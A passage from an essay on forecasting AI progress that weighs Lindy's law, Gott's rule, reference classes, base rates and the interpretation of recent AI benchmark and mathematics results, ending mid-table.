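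Ge and colleagues wanted to show that forecasts of exponential growth are fragile, and they were careful to acknowledge that such growth could plausibly continue. They reasonably pointed out that the data could fit an S-curve. Their argument was weaker when they treated an inflection date estimated from so few points as a finding, particularly as earlier work had shown that such fits tend to place the inflection near the present. *Position*, a later version for the machine-learning conference ICML, keeps the claim that the inflection point has already passed.

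### Bends predicted too early

Scott Alexander gave this paper first place in a "Sigmoid Misidentification Hall Of Fame" in May 2026. In his Astral Codex Ten essay *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, he accepts that all exponentials end but denies that they end at the moment someone analyses them. He also cites the United Nations, which repeatedly predicted that falling birth rates would level off, while in many countries they kept falling at the same pace. His other example is the yearly World Energy Outlook, which repeatedly and wrongly predicted that growth in solar power would level off.

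Three chosen failures can't show how often such predictions fail, and neither could the lists of doubters' mistakes. The failures are more convincing alongside the work of Sandberg and colleagues, which gives a reason to expect S-curve forecasts to err in this direction. Birth rates are an odd example, because they were falling towards a floor, and Alexander says that South Korea's may have reached one in 2025.

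His example of airspeed records is more useful to doubters. As he understands it, the record rose through three or four generations of engines. Each improved until it reached its limits, and a better kind replaced it. The last, the ramjet, reached about 3,500 km/h, and nobody had enough economic or political reason to build a faster successor. A smart engineer could have worked out the ramjet's limit, and a smart economist could have predicted that no country would pay for a faster engine.

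Fisher and Severini describe an old argument for expecting progress to continue. The inventor Ray Kurzweil accepts that each technology follows an S-curve, but claims that each new curve is steeper than the last, so that the "cascade of S-curves" adds up to exponential growth. For airspeed, the cascade continued for several generations of technology and then stopped. Someone who expects new methods to keep AI improving therefore needs to show that companies will still be able to find them and willing to pay for them.

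### Lindy's law

Alexander thinks the best way to predict how long a trend will last is to understand the process behind it. If that is impossible, he recommends Lindy's law, by which something of unknown lifespan should last about as long again as it already has. His example is a visitor who knows nothing about geysers and sees a sign saying that one last erupted 100,000 years ago. It would be an extraordinary coincidence if the visitor had arrived in the last hour before the next eruption. If the sign said ten minutes, an eruption in the next hour would be quite likely.

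The rule follows from assuming that we are looking at a random moment in the trend's life. Suppose that the trend has lasted *T* years and that this is a fraction *f* of its total life, with every value of *f* between 0 and 1 equally likely. Its total life is *T* ÷ *f*. It ends within the next *t* years if *T* ÷ *f* is less than *T* + *t*, which means that *f* is greater than *T* ÷ (*T* + *t*). The probability of this is

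P(ends within *t*) = 1 − *T* ÷ (*T* + *t*) = *t* ÷ (*t* + *T*).

Alexander dates the start of the trend to 2019, so it has lasted seven years, and the probability that it ends within the next two is 2 ÷ 9, or 22%. But this probability depends heavily on the starting date.

| Start of the trend | Age in 2026 | Ends within two years | Ends within five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012, when deep learning began to win image-recognition contests | 14 years | 12.5% | 26% |
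| 2019, Alexander's choice | 7 years | 22% | 42% |
| 2024, when progress appears to have sped up | 2 years | 50% | 71% |

The rule doesn't determine which of these dates to use. Alexander says he is predicting when the trend will next change shape, and if progress sped up in 2024, that was a change of shape. By his own description, the trend should then be dated from 2024, which makes the chance of another change within two years 50%. That change could also be a further acceleration, so neither the 22% nor the 50% is the probability of a slowdown alone.

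Alexander also writes that a process will "on average" continue for as long as it already has, which is true of the median but not of the mean. A seven-year-old trend has a 50% chance of lasting at least another seven years, a 10% chance of lasting another 63, and a 1% chance of lasting another 693. These chances fall so slowly that the mean remaining life is infinite.

The rule's long tail makes little sense for exponential growth. A 12-hour horizon that doubled every seven months would exceed the age of the universe in about 25 years, yet the rule gives a seven-year-old trend a 22% chance of lasting at least another 25 years. The rule can be a sensible guide to the next few years, but over decades it doesn't account for the ceiling that everyone in this argument agrees exists.

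### Gott's rule and its critics

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott proposed the same formula in *Nature* in 1993. He had thought of it in 1969 while visiting the Berlin Wall, which was then eight years old. If his visit came at a random moment in the Wall's life, there was a 50% chance that it fell in the middle half, in which case the Wall would last between 2⅔ and 24 more years. It came down 20 years after his visit. Gott later applied the rule to Broadway plays, the Soviet Union, the human species and himself.

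The physicist Carlton Caves thought Gott's rule had to be wrong because it was supposed to work for anything, regardless of what else we knew about that thing. *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (Caves, 2000) gives the example of a woman celebrating her 50th birthday. By Gott's rule, she has a 50% chance of living past 100 and a one-in-three chance of living past 150. We know these odds are too high because we know roughly how long people live.

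Caves tried to settle the matter with a bet. In 1999 he collected the ages of 24 dogs owned by people in his department and picked the six that were over ten years old. Gott's rule gave each a 50% chance of living to twice its age. Caves offered to bet Gott $1,000 on each dog that it wouldn't, at two-to-one odds in Gott's favour. Gott refused, saying the rule applied only to a dog chosen at random from the whole sample. All six dogs had died by the middle of 2008, and Caves would have won every bet.

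Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, a later paper with the same main title, explains what went wrong. If we pick a dog at random without knowing its age, there is a 50% chance that it is in the first half of its life. Once we know its age, we should use what we know about how long dogs live. Let *S*(*T*) be the share of comparable things that last at least *T* years. The chance that one of age *T* lasts another *t* years is

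*S*(*T* + *t*) ÷ *S*(*T*).

This equals Gott's answer, *T* ÷ (*T* + *t*), if *S*(*T*) falls in proportion to 1 ÷ *T*. Half the things that reach one year must then reach two, half of those must reach four, and so on, with no typical lifespan. The rule fails for dogs because they do have a typical lifespan.

Whether trends in technology behave like this is an empirical question. If half of all trends that had lasted seven years went on to last 14, and those trends were comparable to AI, Lindy's law would be a good guide to how long a seven-year-old AI trend will last. Alexander doesn't present such data. His geyser example makes the rule feel natural, but the visitor in it knows nothing about geysers.

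Other philosophers have been more sympathetic to Gott's argument. *Gott's Doomsday Argument* (Monton and Roush, 2001) called it self-refuting, but in 2005 Monton added a note saying he now thought it mostly right in the absence of other information. *How to Predict Future Duration from Present Age* (Kierland and Monton, 2005) defends the idea that in many circumstances an older process is likely to last longer. Caves agrees that the rule is the best available when nobody can identify a typical time scale, so the dispute is less about the formula than about how often we are that ignorant.

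### Limits on computing power, data and electricity

We aren't completely ignorant about AI. Alexander himself says that forecasters understand how data centres work and what they cost. They are less sure how long researchers will keep finding new sources of training data, and nobody fully understands why larger models trained on more data keep getting better.

Doubters' strongest argument comes from spending on computing, the best-understood part of AI progress. Suppose that progress at the present pace required this spending to triple every year, starting from $100 billion. It would reach $2.7 trillion after three years and $24 trillion after five, about a fifth of what the world now produces in a year. These figures are only an illustration, but growth in spending has to slow at some point, and when that happens depends on how much money there is, not on how long the trend has already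 lasted.

Electricity can impose a limit sooner, because power stations and grid connections take years to build. Some gains also come from changes that companies can't repeat. If a company raises the share of its computing power used for reinforcement learning from 1% to 50%, the amount available for that use increases 50-fold once. After that, it can grow only about as fast as total computing power. The post about time horizons growing tenfold a year predicted for this reason that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027.

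Progress can continue even if spending grows more slowly. If computing power triples every year and better methods also triple what companies can do with it, the effective amount grows ninefold a year. The effective amount would still grow 3.9-fold a year if growth in computing power fell to 30%. If time horizons depend on the logarithm of this amount, progress would continue at 62% of its earlier pace, and a doubling time of four months would lengthen to about six and a half. The slowdown could be larger, because researchers need computing power to find better methods, or smaller, if AI systems take over more of the research.

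Predictions that a shortage of training data will stop AI progress have a further problem. Alexander points out that researchers keep finding new ways to generate data when the old supply runs short. A doubter therefore has to show both that human writing is running out and that nothing else can replace it.

According to Alexander, forecasters who have studied these limits think companies can keep scaling up AI at the current rate for "another few years", and perhaps faster after that if AI speeds up its own development. A few years is probably less than the median of seven years under Lindy's law, the rule he offers to people who distrust the forecasters' detailed models. So on his own account, those models give doubters at least as much reason to expect a change as Lindy's law does.

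Caves adds that watching a process as it unfolds is usually more informative than general knowledge about how long such processes last. For AI, watching test results alone may give a late warning, because growth on a logistic curve has barely slowed a year before the midpoint. Watching inputs such as spending, chip supply and new power connections is probably more useful, since they could slow before the models' progress does.

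### Who has to make the case

Alexander puts the burden of proof on anyone who claims that AI will never reach some alarming level. If they have a model of AI progress, they should say what it assumes about data centres and better algorithms, and where other people's models go wrong. If they have no model, they should explain why they don't use Lindy's law. Fisher and Severini instead put a heavy burden on those who say AI's transformation of society is inevitable.

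These demands don't conflict, because both are aimed at people who make strong claims. Someone who says only that the trend might well change within five years doesn't need to answer Alexander's challenge, since the chance of that under Lindy's law is 42%. Someone who is 80% sure that the trend will end within two years does need to answer it. The odds of that under Lindy's law are 2 to 7, and 80% is odds of 4 to 1, so they would need evidence that is 14 times as likely if they are right as if they are wrong. "All exponentials become sigmoids" isn't such evidence, because it is true whether the trend ends within two years or later.

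A forecast that the trend will certainly continue until 2031 is just as hard to defend, because the same rule gives it only a 58% chance. One commenter on Astral Codex Ten wanted proponents to compare their predictions with the many failed ones of the past and explain why they couldn't have the same blind spots. Another replied that doubters have to explain why progress should stop at AI agents after passing through every earlier stage. Both requests are fair, but being unable to answer them doesn't show that someone is wrong.

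### Waiting for a new paradigm

Some doubters expect AI to keep improving but think that large language models can never become AGI. They believe AGI would need a new paradigm, meaning a fundamentally different method, and conclude that it must be far away. Alexander disputes this conclusion in a sequel, Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, but doesn't argue that language models are enough.

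He applies Lindy's law to the wait for the next breakthrough. Researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, nine years ago, so he expects an equally important advance in about nine years. He dates modern deep learning to 2010, so he expects an advance of that size in about 16 years. The chance reaches 25% when *t* ÷ (*t* + *T*) equals a quarter, which makes *t* a third of *T*. That is three years for an advance as large as the transformer and a little over five for one as large as deep learning, about as soon as many people expect AGI from language models alone.

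The same calculation weakens the forecast of Ge and colleagues. Alexander dates the advance that produced reasoning models to 2024, so the rule gives a 50% chance of another advance of that size by 2028. Even if Ge and colleagues are right about the plateau, it might be short.

But the estimate for larger advances is based on very few cases. In Alexander's list, the landmark before modern deep learning is the multi-layer perceptron, an early neural network that came 43 years earlier, in 1967. If advances of that size arrived at random, once every 43 years on average, the chance of one within five years would be about 11%, less than half his figure. He argues that the next one should come sooner because there are now far more researchers, and AI may help them. That is a good reason to assume a gap shorter than 43 years, but it depends on an argument about how research works, and Lindy's law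 was meant to give estimates without such arguments.

The rule estimates when an advance as important as the transformer will arrive, not what that advance will be. AGI might need a particular advance, such as a system that keeps learning while it works, or several of them, in which case an equally important discovery about something else would not be enough.

Alexander thinks a new method would spread quickly. It took five years to get from the transformer to ChatGPT, but he says most of that time went on scaling up, and companies now have the computing power. He also expects them to look seriously for alternatives only once language models stop improving, and then to need only a few months to try the proposals they already have. This assumes that one of those proposals works, whereas after the ramjet there was no successor that anyone was prepared to build.

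## Which past cases to compare AI with

Forecasters who use Lindy's law get different answers depending on which start date they choose for the AI trend. Those who reason from past cases similarly have to choose what to compare AI with, and its own last few years, electricity and earlier AI booms each give a different base rate.

Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Suppose an insurer wants to know how likely a 60-year-old man is to reach 80. He smokes and runs marathons. Among people his age, 45% of smokers and 80% of marathon runners reach 80. Both figures can be accurate, and he belongs to both classes. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest class with reliable statistics, which here would be marathon runners who smoke. But if nobody has collected those statistics, the rule doesn't help, because neither remaining class is narrower than the other.

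Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that this problem affects the main definitions of probability other than frequency, at least in any version that gives useful guidance. Many philosophers had thought it affected only the frequency definition. He suggests treating every probability as conditional. The man then has one probability of reaching 80 given that he smokes and another given that he runs marathons, and the two don't contradict each other. Hájek concedes that this leaves the practical problem unsolved, because the insurer still has to decide which figure to use.

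An insurer with a million customers can test which ways of grouping them predict best. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* (2025) argues that making many predictions at once reduces the problem in this way, though statistics alone can't solve it for an individual case. Forecasters can test their reference classes on dozens of AI benchmarks, but they can't test them on repeated arrivals of advanced AI, because it will arrive only once.

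### When past cases improve a forecast

Psychologists recommend the outside view because people tend to treat their own problem as unique. Kahneman and Lovallo (1993) argue in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* that people's forecasts are too optimistic because they base them on plans and scenarios and neglect how similar efforts turned out.

Daniel Kahneman had made this mistake himself. In the 1970s he assembled a team to write a school textbook on judgement and decision making. After about a year, he recalls in *Beware the ‘inside view’*, he asked everyone to write down how long a finished draft would take, and the guesses ran from 18 months to two and a half years. When he then asked Seymour Fox, the team's curriculum expert, about similar teams, Fox said that about 40% had never finished, and that he couldn't think of one that had finished in less than seven years or taken more than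 ten. Fox's own guess had been as optimistic as everyone else's, but the book took eight more years.

Kahneman calls the accuracy of Fox's figures a fluke and doesn't offer it as evidence for the method. He advises starting from the base rate and adjusting it for what is special about the case. Fox thought the team was slightly below average, so its prospects were slightly worse than the base rate. Kahneman adds that the method works only if the reference class is properly chosen.

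Other studies support the method for fairly routine tasks. Yudkowsky's *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* describes an experiment in which people who planned their Christmas shopping in detail expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, while people who made no such plan expected to finish four days before. On average, both groups finished three days before. Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer, in *Robust analogizing and the outside view*, found that investors made better private-equity decisions when they used a whole class of comparable cases than when they used a few examples they knew well. *From Nobel Prize to project management* quotes the American Planning Association, which recommends the method for non-routine projects too, but in addition to traditional forecasts.

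Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks predicting from past cases works for Christmas shopping because there are many past cases, and the new one differs from them no more than they differ from each other. His dialogue *The Outside View's Domain* gives an example of someone mistakenly applying the method to a different kind of task. They always finish their Christmas shopping a day before Christmas, so they expect to finish a textbook a day before the deadline.

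By this standard, the outside view is a good way to predict the next model's score on an existing test, because dozens of models have been scored on similar tests. But no past case is close enough to superintelligence to make it a good way to predict the effect on the economy.

### Recent AI progress and other long trends

Proponents most often compare next year's AI with the AI of the past few years. These are the most similar cases available, since the same companies are using related methods and running many of the same tests. But the years of an unfinished boom can't include the one in which it ends, so someone making the same comparison in the last good year of any boom would also have found only successes.

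AI can also be compared with a larger class of technologies that improved steadily for decades. Fisher and Severini trace this comparison to Vernor Vinge and Ray Kurzweil, who took the exponential growth of microchips as a template for technology in general. The comparison is useful because chips kept improving through many changes of design, and AI could do the same. But people remember microchips because the trend lasted so long, and part of it did stop.

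For decades, each generation of chips carried out a single sequence of instructions faster than the last. This trend broke down around 2004 because smaller transistors leaked too much current and gave off too much heat. In the discussion under *Model Combination and Adjustment* (2013), a researcher who had studied the industry's forecasts reported that engineers had known of the problem for years. The 2001 edition of the industry's roadmap warned that chips could hit a limit as early as 2003. Yet he found nobody who had predicted that this would happen, and the speeds in the 2001 to 2005 roadmaps were far too high, although the industry described them as targets.

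The number of transistors on a chip kept growing after 2004, and manufacturers used the extra ones to run several sequences of instructions at once. Extending the trend in transistor counts would therefore have produced a correct forecast, but extending the trend in speed would not. The closest parallel in AI would be a limit that experts already know about and expect to get around, such as the supply of electricity or training data.

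### Earlier booms, slow adoption and failed prophecies

Doubters often point out that two earlier AI booms both ended in a collapse of funding. The first began in the 1950s. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill told the British government's research council that the field had not delivered what it promised, and Britain and the United States both cut their support. The second came in the 1980s, when companies bought expert systems, programs that applied rules written by human specialists. These were expensive to maintain, and the market for the special computers that ran them collapsed in 1987.

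These booms are relevant because AI companies again depend on investors who expect much more than the technology has delivered. But AI earned very little in 1973, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic together passed $100 billion in annualised revenue in 2026. Progress can also continue after funding collapses. In 1989, during the second slump, Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Labs trained a neural network to read handwritten postcodes, using methods that later became central to deep learning. A collapse might do more damage today, though, because progress now depends on very large investments in computing power.

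General-purpose technologies, which many industries can use, are a better comparison for AI's effect on the economy. The economic historian Paul David found that in 1899, nearly two decades after the first public power stations, electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power that drove machinery in American factories. Their share took roughly another two decades to reach half. Factories built around one big steam engine gained little from swapping it for an electric motor, and the large gains came only after owners redesigned the building and the work.

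Companies adopting AI also have to reorganise, which takes time however capable the models are. But they can use a new model over the internet on the day it comes out, without waiting for anyone to wire the country. If AI could do much of the reorganising, the delay might be shorter still. The history of electricity is also no guide to how fast AI will improve, because a technology can improve quickly even if it spreads slowly.

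The least favourable class for proponents is the set of all predictions that a new world is about to begin. *Reference class of the unclassreferenceable*, a LessWrong post by taw, puts the success rate of such beliefs at 0%, so it considers a technological singularity very unlikely. The class is a useful reminder that people have often felt certain they were living just before a great change. However, it gives a prophet's vision the same credibility as an engineer's measured trend. It also leaves out new worlds that arrived without a famous prediction, such as the one that followed the Industrial Revolution.

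### Why one rule gives both 80% and 25%

Laplace's rule of succession can make two of these classes seem to contradict each other. If AI made sustained progress in each of the last three years, the rule gives a probability of (3 + 1) ÷ (3 + 2), or 80%, that it will do so again next year. If both earlier booms ended in collapse, the rule gives a probability of (0 + 1) ÷ (2 + 2), or 25%, that the present boom will not.

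Most of this gap arises because the two figures cover different lengths of time. The 80% is the chance of one more good year, while the 25% is the chance that the boom never collapses. The doubters' 25% is also less informative than it looks, because it is based on booms that have already ended, and few or none of those were likely to have avoided collapse.

To compare the classes fairly, we can count the earlier booms in years too. If the first lasted from 1956 to 1974 and the second from 1980 to 1987, there were 25 boom years, and two of them ended in a collapse. Counting the other 23 as successes gives a (23 + 1) ÷ (25 + 2), or 89%, chance of getting through another year. For longer periods, we multiply the yearly chances, adding each successful year to the record before calculating the next. For example, after three good years out of three, the chance of two more is 4/5 × 5/6, or 67%.

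| How much longer the boom lasts | Based on three recent years | Based on 25 years of earlier booms |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 more year | 80% | 89% |
| At least 5 more years | 44% | 58% |
| At least 10 more years | 29% | 36% |

When both classes are applied to the same question, the doubters' class is more favourable to AI, mainly because it contains more years and Laplace's rule gives cautious estimates for short records. If proponents counted 14 good years since 2012 instead of three, their figure for next year would rise to 94%.

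Some of the disagreement remains, because the table equates a year of progress with a year without a funding collapse. Investors could keep funding models that barely improve, or stop funding models that are improving quickly.

A forecaster who trusts both classes can take a weighted average of their figures. Equal weights on the figures in the table give 84% for one more year and 51% for five. The original figures, 80% and 25%, give 52.5% with equal weights and 66% with three-quarters of the weight on the recent years. Neither of those results is a forecast of anything, because each averages the chance of one more year with the chance of lasting forever.

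### Reference class tennis

Yudkowsky has argued for two decades that people use the outside view to make weak analogies about AI seem stronger than they are. In 2005 he told the economist Robin Hanson that there was no outside view of when AI would arrive, because nothing in the past was similar enough. Hanson suggested comparing AI with other predicted events that people had called unprecedented, and counting how often those events happened and how long they took.

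Yudkowsky (2005), in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, objected that when Hanson proposed such a collection, he already had a good idea of what it would contain. Nobody had compiled a list, so someone would also have to choose the predictions, and would probably remember the ones that suited their case. In Kahneman's story, by contrast, the class was obvious and an expert already knew the outcomes. Hanson had conceded that people can bias an outside view, but said they can bias any other analysis too.

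Hanson and Yudkowsky debated AI at length again in 2008, in blog posts later collected as a book. By then Hanson preferred to compare AI with the few times when growth had sped up permanently. In the figures Yudkowsky quotes, animal brains doubled in size every 34 million years, the population of human hunters every 230,000 years, and farmers every 860 years, while the industrial economy now doubles about every 15 years. Each rate after the first is 57 to 267 times as fast as the one before. Dividing 15 years by those factors gives a next doubling time of three to 14 weeks, though Hanson himself estimated one to two weeks.

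Hanson's comparison suggests an economy that doubles within weeks, while taw's suggests that nothing much will happen. Yudkowsky called this kind of dispute "reference class tennis". If he had to choose a class, he would compare self-improving AI with the origin of life and with the point at which human design began to outdo evolution. The LessWrong Wiki's *Outside view* gives a more everyday example, in which one person forecasts the effects of the internet by comparing it with agriculture and another by comparing it with television. Neither can persuade the other by appealing to the "outside view", because both are already using one.

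Yudkowsky particularly disliked the suggestion that anyone who went on arguing about the details was just showing off. He said experiments on homework and shopping can't show that people should stop thinking about how self-improving AI might work. Hanson replied that he had spent more time than most people on those details and had never tried to end the discussion. He objected that Yudkowsky's reasoning relied on abstractions such as "intelligence" and "self-improving", and he wanted to know how well people had done when they used them before.

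Yudkowsky is right that a forecast based on four growth rates, or on a list of failed prophecies, deserves less trust than one based on hundreds of similar homework assignments. But the weakness of those comparisons doesn't make a causal account of how AI will improve itself reliable. Such an account also needs a track record, and neither side of that debate had much of one.

In *Taboo “Outside View”*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2021) proposed that people stop saying "outside view" and name the method they were using, for example by saying "I'm deferring to the markets". He listed the methods he had heard people call outside views, including extrapolating a trend, deferring to experts, correcting for a suspected bias and distrusting anything that sounds strange. He guessed that only about 20% of uses of the phrase involved a reference class. His lists of outside views and inside views both included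 a forecasting model by Ajeya Cotra. He argued that the evidence for reference classes was making other methods seem respectable, though they had never been tested in the same way.

A later reviewer agreed that people should be more specific but thought a permanent ban went too far, since people misuse the word "truth" too. Another commenter kept the terms because they distinguish reasoning based on patterns from reasoning about mechanisms. Kokotajlo stood by his proposal. In arguments about AI, it helps to name the method clearly, because "the outside view says this is unlikely" could mean that someone has counted 50 cases or that the idea sounds odd to them.

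Kokotajlo's record counts against relying only on past cases. Williams notes that Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario of AI's development up to 2026 has held up surprisingly well. It was a detailed story about the future, the kind of forecast that Kahneman and Lovallo warn against. However, it is one success, and people remember it because it succeeded.

### Do extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence?

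Williams bases his scepticism partly on the maxim that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, which he applies to the prediction that AI will bring the largest and fastest transformation in human history within a few years. The maxim follows from Bayes' rule, which multiplies the starting odds of a claim by the likelihood ratio of the evidence. A claim with lower starting odds therefore needs a larger ratio to reach the same final odds.

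The starting odds again depend on the reference class. If farming and industry were the only comparable transformations in the past 10,000 years, there has been one every 5,000 years on average, and the chance of another in any five-year period is about 0.1%. If we instead apply Lindy's law to the roughly 300 years since industrial growth began, the chance of a new kind of growth within five years is 5 ÷ 305, or about 1.6%, which is still low but 16 times the first estimate.

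Evidence can overcome priors like these faster than the maxim suggests. Suppose each piece of evidence is four times as likely if the transformation is coming as if it isn't. Three independent pieces would multiply the odds by 64, enough to raise a probability of 1.6% to just over 50%. Five would multiply the odds by 1,024, enough to raise 0.1% to just over 50%. In practice it would take more pieces, because much of the evidence about AI has a common cause and so isn't independent.

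The evidence doesn't have to be spectacular either, because its strength depends on how rarely it would appear if the claim were false. Any particular set of winning lottery numbers has a prior probability of one in many millions, yet we are right to believe the newspaper that prints it, because a newspaper would hardly ever print those exact numbers if they were wrong.

A spectacular result can therefore be weak evidence for the transformation. Williams reports that in November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic, working with Claude, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, and that the proof has since been independently verified. Someone who had given AI a 1% chance of contributing to such a proof by 2030 should now accept that it has. But someone who expects very capable AI and slow economic change might also have expected the proof.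 If the proof was only twice as likely if a transformation is near, it raises a 1.6% probability of the transformation to about 3.2%. METR's finding that AI is speeding up research at Anthropic is more relevant, because proponents expect faster research to be one of the steps toward the transformation.

The maxim is also easy to apply to the wrong claim. An economic transformation by 2031 would be extraordinary compared with all of human history, but another large rise in test scores next year would not be. After several years of such rises, a sudden stop would be more surprising.

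A low base rate isn't always the best place to start, either. In the comments on taw's post, Yudkowsky pointed out that before 1903 nobody had built a working aeroplane or a perpetual motion machine. Yet people could already have seen that the aeroplane was more plausible, because birds fly and perpetual motion contradicts well-understood physics. Superhuman AI is more like the aeroplane, since human brains are physical systems that are intelligent. That makes it hard to call superhuman AI impossible, but it is very weak evidence about when it might be built.

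### Choosing a class in practice

A forecaster should define what they are predicting before looking for past cases. Sarma and colleagues cite a survey in which AI researchers' median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Two people could look at the same evidence and differ by 69 years because one is forecasting what AI can do and the other is forecasting what employers will have automated. Even with the same definition, changing the wording of the question can move the answer by 10 to 15 years.

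Giving results from several reference classes is also better than defending one as the obvious choice. One commenter on *Model Combination and Adjustment* praised its suggestion to say "an outside view" instead of "the outside view". If the classes give similar results, the choice between them hardly matters. If the results differ widely, readers can see that the forecast depends on the choice, and can check whether the classes are being used to answer the same question.

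A set of past cases deserves more weight if it was compiled for another purpose, because the forecaster couldn't have chosen the cases to fit the answer. Farmer and Lafond's data on 53 technologies are a good example for forecasts of steady improvement, since they weren't collected to settle an argument about AI.

Finally, forecasters should say in advance what would make them change the weights. One more year of progress wouldn't help much in choosing between the two classes in the table, because its probability was 80% under one and 89% under the other. A fall in AI companies' revenue followed by cancelled data centres would be a good reason to give more weight to the earlier booms. Sarma and colleagues suggest two signs that would count against forecasts of slow progress: AI systems completing software projects of several weeks on their own, and AI automating more than half of AI research.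 The week-long tasks that models reportedly finished in 2026 come fairly close to the first, but a test task with a clear goal is usually easier than a whole project.

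## What a new test result shows about ability

People can agree on a test result and still disagree about what ability it shows. Philosophers have named two mistakes people make here. Some proponents treat every good result as progress towards general intelligence, while some doubters dismiss good results because the system is "only predicting the next word".

### The first-step fallacy

Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a philosopher and linguist who worked on machine translation in the 1950s, wrote in 1960 that early success had led many people to expect a working system soon. He argued that the many problems researchers had solved quickly were the easy ones, and that the few left were very hard. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus developed the point in *A History of First Step Fallacies* (2012). The fallacy is to assume that AI research has always moved along a single line that ends in human-level intelligence,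 so that any improvement brings it closer. His brother Stuart compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree had made progress towards landing on the moon. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist, lists the same mistake first among the four fallacies in *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021).

Bar-Hillel thought that no existing or imaginable program could work out what "pen" means in "The box was in the pen" when the sentence is about a boy finding his toy box. People know that it means a playpen, because a toy box doesn't fit inside a writing pen. Language models now work this out easily. Bar-Hillel was right that machine translation was much further from finished in 1960 than its supporters believed, but wrong that it would never be finished. An early success doesn't show whether the rest of a problem will be solved.

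To avoid the fallacy, a proponent has to show that the ability extends beyond the test. In 2019, Timothy Niven and Hung-Yu Kao checked this for BERT, a language model that had scored 77% on a test of identifying the unstated assumption that makes an argument work. People without training scored 80%. Niven and Kao found that words such as "not" appeared more often in the correct answers. When they added a reversed version of each question, so that these words no longer indicated the correct answer, the model did no better than chance. Its 77% had therefore come from these word cues and was not evidence of progress towards reasoning.

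Results on unrelated abilities also help show how general a gain is. In Cotra's grading of her 2026 forecasts, maths was furthest ahead of schedule and logistics was roughly on schedule, so at least part of the gain in maths seems to be specific to maths. A maths result would be good evidence of general progress if the models that improved at maths had improved just as much at everything else.

### The redescription fallacy

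*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), by Raphaël Millière and Cameron Buckner, describes the opposite mistake of concluding that a language model can't reason because it only predicts the next word or only multiplies matrices. That description may be accurate, but the conclusion follows only if nothing that works this way can reason. Millière and Buckner compare the argument to saying that a piano can't produce harmony because it is a collection of hammers hitting strings. The same argument would imply that brains can't think because they are collections of firing neurons.

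A critic who commits this fallacy hasn't shown that a model can't reason, but the model may still be unable to. Looking inside the model can provide better evidence. In *Emergent World Representations*, Kenneth Li and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of earlier moves. It never received the rules or a picture of the board. When they used the network's internal activity to work out the state of each square, they were wrong about 2% of the time, compared with 26% for an untrained network. When they altered the activity to represent a different position, the model's predictions changed to moves that were legal in that position. This shows that the model predicted moves partly by keeping track of the board.

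A doubter can use the same kind of evidence to deny an ability. Niven and Kao denied that BERT could follow arguments because they had found the shortcut it was using and shown that it failed without that shortcut, not because it was a statistical system.

### Whether an earlier model could already do it

People need to check that a result is new before they ask what it shows about a model. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a manager at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, the model had found the solutions in existing papers. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that listed the problems as open, explained that "open" there meant only that he didn't know of a solution.

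In May 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model resolved a problem posed by Erdős, who had asked how to arrange points on a plane so that as many pairs as possible are exactly the same distance apart. He thought a known arrangement was essentially the best, but the model found a better one. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, this was the first time a language model had resolved a somewhat famous problem.

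Erik Hoel, a neuroscientist and writer, accepted the discovery but questioned what people inferred from it. In The Intrinsic Perspective's *But Dumbo could already fly?*, he argued that the result could show that models were getting smarter only if earlier models couldn't have produced it. OpenAI might have searched through many Erdős problems until it found one that was unusually easy for AI, or found a better way of prompting. The mathematician Xiao Ma had already led a public model, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, to the same disproof, with few hints by Hoel's reading of the transcript. Ma told the model that a disproof was known, asked for some profound ideas, and asked it to develop one of them. Hoel compared these hints to the feather that Dumbo the elephant believes he needs in order to fly.

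Hoel reports that Noam Brown, who leads OpenAI's work on reasoning, replied that the new model made such discoveries easier. Hoel and Brown could both be right. Suppose the old model finds the disproof once in 1,000 attempts and the new one once in 20. In 1,000 attempts, the old model has a 63% chance of finding it at least once, so a single success can't distinguish the two models, even though the new one needs a fiftieth as many attempts on average. The hint probably also helped more than Hoel allows, because Erdős expected the opposite answer and a model told that a disproof exists doesn't waste time looking for a proof.

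A fair comparison would choose a set of open problems in advance, give both models the same prompts and computing budget, keep later publications away from them, and count the solutions. Such a comparison matters for judging whether progress is fast, but much less for judging what AI can do. Ma's experiment is awkward for doubters because it means that a model already on sale had an ability nobody had noticed.

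Hoel also asked why public models weren't solving many more problems if they were so close. More results soon followed, and in July Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude Fable 5 to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, a decades-old claim in algebra. Several independent mathematicians have verified the disproof, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*. In October OpenAI released hundreds of results at once. Roberts counts more than 350 in *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’*, and notes that some of the papers were later corrected or withdrawn. These later results make it very unlikely that the Erdős result was an isolated stroke of luck. Hoel's request for a control still stands, because the increase could come from better models, more computing power, or more people asking.

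### The success rate

A model can also look much better or worse depending on the success rate required. On METR's original tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at a 50% success rate and 27 minutes at 80%. Marcus complains that there is no data at 95% or 99%.

METR's curve gives a rough idea of what those figures would be. It assumes that each doubling in the length of a task reduces the odds of success by the same factor, so the two published figures determine the rest. For a success rate *p*,

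task length = 289 minutes × ((1 − *p*) ÷ *p*)^1.71,

where 289 minutes is the 50% time horizon and the exponent is chosen to give 27 minutes at 80%.

| Success rate | Task length for Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|
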